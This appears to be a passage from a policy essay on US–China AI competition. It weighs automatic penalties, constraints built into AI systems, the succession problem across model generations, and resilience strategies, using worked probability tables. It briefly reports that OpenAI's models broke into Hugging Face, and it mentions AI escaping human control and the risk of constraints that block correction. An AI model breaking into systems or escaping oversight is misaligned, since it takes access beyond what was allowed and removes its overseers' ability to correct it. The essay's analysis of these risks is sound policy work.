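Every such mechanism gives the rival something to attack. A rival could jam the sensors of an active shield so that the leader's weapons stayed locked during an attack. It could trigger an automatic penalty by forging evidence of a first strike, shutting down the leader's data centres. The heavier the penalty, the more certain the leader would need to be that nobody could fake the trigger. Letting people cancel a false alarm would solve that problem, but it would also let an aggressive leader cancel a real one.

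If the rival's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, it can already punish the leader for exploiting its advantage. The leader cannot take this penalty back, and it does not become trivial as the leader's economy grows. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon concludes that new ways of harming another country from a distance would only add to the vulnerability that nuclear states already share. The leader could therefore show restraint by not developing the means to find the rival's submarines or stop a retaliatory strike. Patell and Guest leave such measures aside because they would prevent a decisive advantage, and the leader would then have no such advantage to promise not to exploit.

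### Constraining the next system

Past arms control agreements never had to cover a weapon that designs its own replacement. If this year's AI refuses to help dominate another country but does most of the work of building next year's AI, the promise may last only a year. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. For the promise to last, a constrained system would have to refuse to help build any successor without the same constraint, and each successor would have to follow the same rule.

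A faster research loop makes it harder to promise restraint credibly. Suppose each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing the constraint on intact, and a laboratory produces four generations a year. The constraint then has a 96 per cent chance of surviving the year. If automated research raised the rate to 40 generations a year, the chance would fall to 67 per cent. The rival in the game attacks if it thinks the risk of domination is above 30 per cent, so it would attack if it assumed that an unconstrained leader would dominate it. This calculation treats failures as independent, which they might not be, since a method that has worked 30 times may be sound. But the rival would also have trouble checking that the constraint had survived. If inspectors needed two months to examine a model, the laboratory would have replaced it about six times by the time they finished.

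Automation can also make a promise of restraint more credible. Human researchers could build an unconstrained successor without the constrained system's help, but they would be much slower if their laboratory relied on AI. If AI made research ten times faster, a forbidden project that would take six months with its help would take people five years on their own. This protection disappears if the leader has kept an older model without the constraint, which would be easy to hide.

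The constraint would also have to cover what the AI invents. A system that refused to plan an attack on submarines might still discover the superconductor that Pruet and colleagues imagine, and the navy could then put it into a sensor without the system's help. Refusing all research with possible military uses would close that gap, but it would also rule out much of the medicine and materials science that make the technology worth having.

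Even a constraint that worked perfectly would be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a constraint that nobody can remove would limit that ability. Patell and Guest add that someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent. The Chinese commentators discussed earlier worry more about AI escaping human control than about American domination, so a promise that depended on machines nobody could correct might alarm them more than no promise at all.

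A lighter approach would also apply the automatic penalty if the leader began building an unconstrained system. Someone would still have to detect the project, which brings back the problem of secret data centres.

### Two strategies that rely less on promises

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy that would require less trust, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry able to withstand attacks. Mazarr gives priority to this resilience, which would include dispersed and hardened data centres, better cybersecurity, training for the public, and plans for keeping essential services running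 during a disruption.

He offers this as an alternative to the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. In his view, neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, neither would know when to strike, and a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could block the attack. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because the Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack and did not require either to threaten a first strike.

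Under Mazarr's pledge, the leader would promise to leave the other side's laboratories alone but would make no binding promise to restrain its use of its own power, although he also favours showing restraint with new capabilities. A trailing state can easily keep a pledge not to attack while it feels safe, but this becomes hard once it expects to be dominated. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

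He is relaxed about this because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so that neither state gains a complete advantage. In February 2026 he also predicted that the first in a series of dangerous incidents, including some caused by AI acting on its own, might come within months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July. The incident supports his view that smaller dangers will arrive first, but it is not evidence that power will shift gradually. If automated research accelerated as fast as Chan and colleagues estimate, there would be little time to build on the pledges, and states would have to rely mostly on resilience.

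Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies even more on resilience. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Under their strategy, the United States would put avoiding disaster first and keep as many options open as possible for later leaders. It would also prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so the strategy would be useful even to a state that had fallen behind.

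Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explains that this approach is appealing because a promise or threat works only if the rival believes it, whereas a dispersed data centre is already there when the rival decides. But the country has to pay for most of these defences in advance, some slow its own research, and the rival can look for whatever remains unprotected.

Mueller adds that making an attack unlikely to succeed does not deter it if the attacker has little to lose by trying. In the earlier table, covert sabotage was worthwhile for a state that put its chance of being dominated above 20 per cent. Better security that halved the saboteurs' chance of success would raise that threshold only to 40 per cent. A badly frightened rival would still attempt sabotage, because better security protects the leader without making the rival any safer.

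### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise of restraint would be very difficult to make if the rival were sure that the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Several measures together might be enough, but probably only with technical breakthroughs. They think real governments will be less certain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

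The game shows how much these doubts help. The rival still attacks if it puts the overall risk of domination above 30 per cent, but that risk is now the product of three probabilities. The rival would wait as long as the probability of the leader exploiting its advantage is no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the leader gets it, if it is possible | Rival waits if the chance of exploitation is no higher than |
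|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 47% |
| 70% | 70% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the rival starts out 80 per cent sure that a leader with a decisive advantage would exploit it. In the bottom row it waits anyway, but in the others it attacks unless the leader can reassure it. The leader then adopts three measures, perhaps a law, a deposit of chips abroad and a rule in its AI systems. The rival thinks each has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping an aggressive government. If the measures work independently, the chance of exploitation falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. Three measures that the rival doubts individually are therefore enough to make it wait in the second and third rows, but not in the top row.

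But the measures might all fail for the same reason. A president who ignored Congress might also order engineers to remove the rule from the AI and send troops to recover the chips. If the three measures always failed together, they would give no more protection than one, and the chance of exploitation would be 64 per cent. The rival would then attack in every row but the last. Three weak measures therefore give more protection if they depend on different people than if they all depend on the president. This is a good argument for a deposit held by another country, which an American government cannot cancel by itself.

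A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs reassurance for only that long, so it has less reason to worry about changes of government in the leading state.

Resilience also makes a modest promise more effective. If the leader spread out its data centres so that an attack had only an even chance of working, the rival would attack only if it put the overall risk above 60 per cent. With three independent measures, the rival would wait even in the top row, where it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. If the measures would all fail together, it would still attack in that row, where the risk is 64 per cent, just above the threshold, but would wait in the others.
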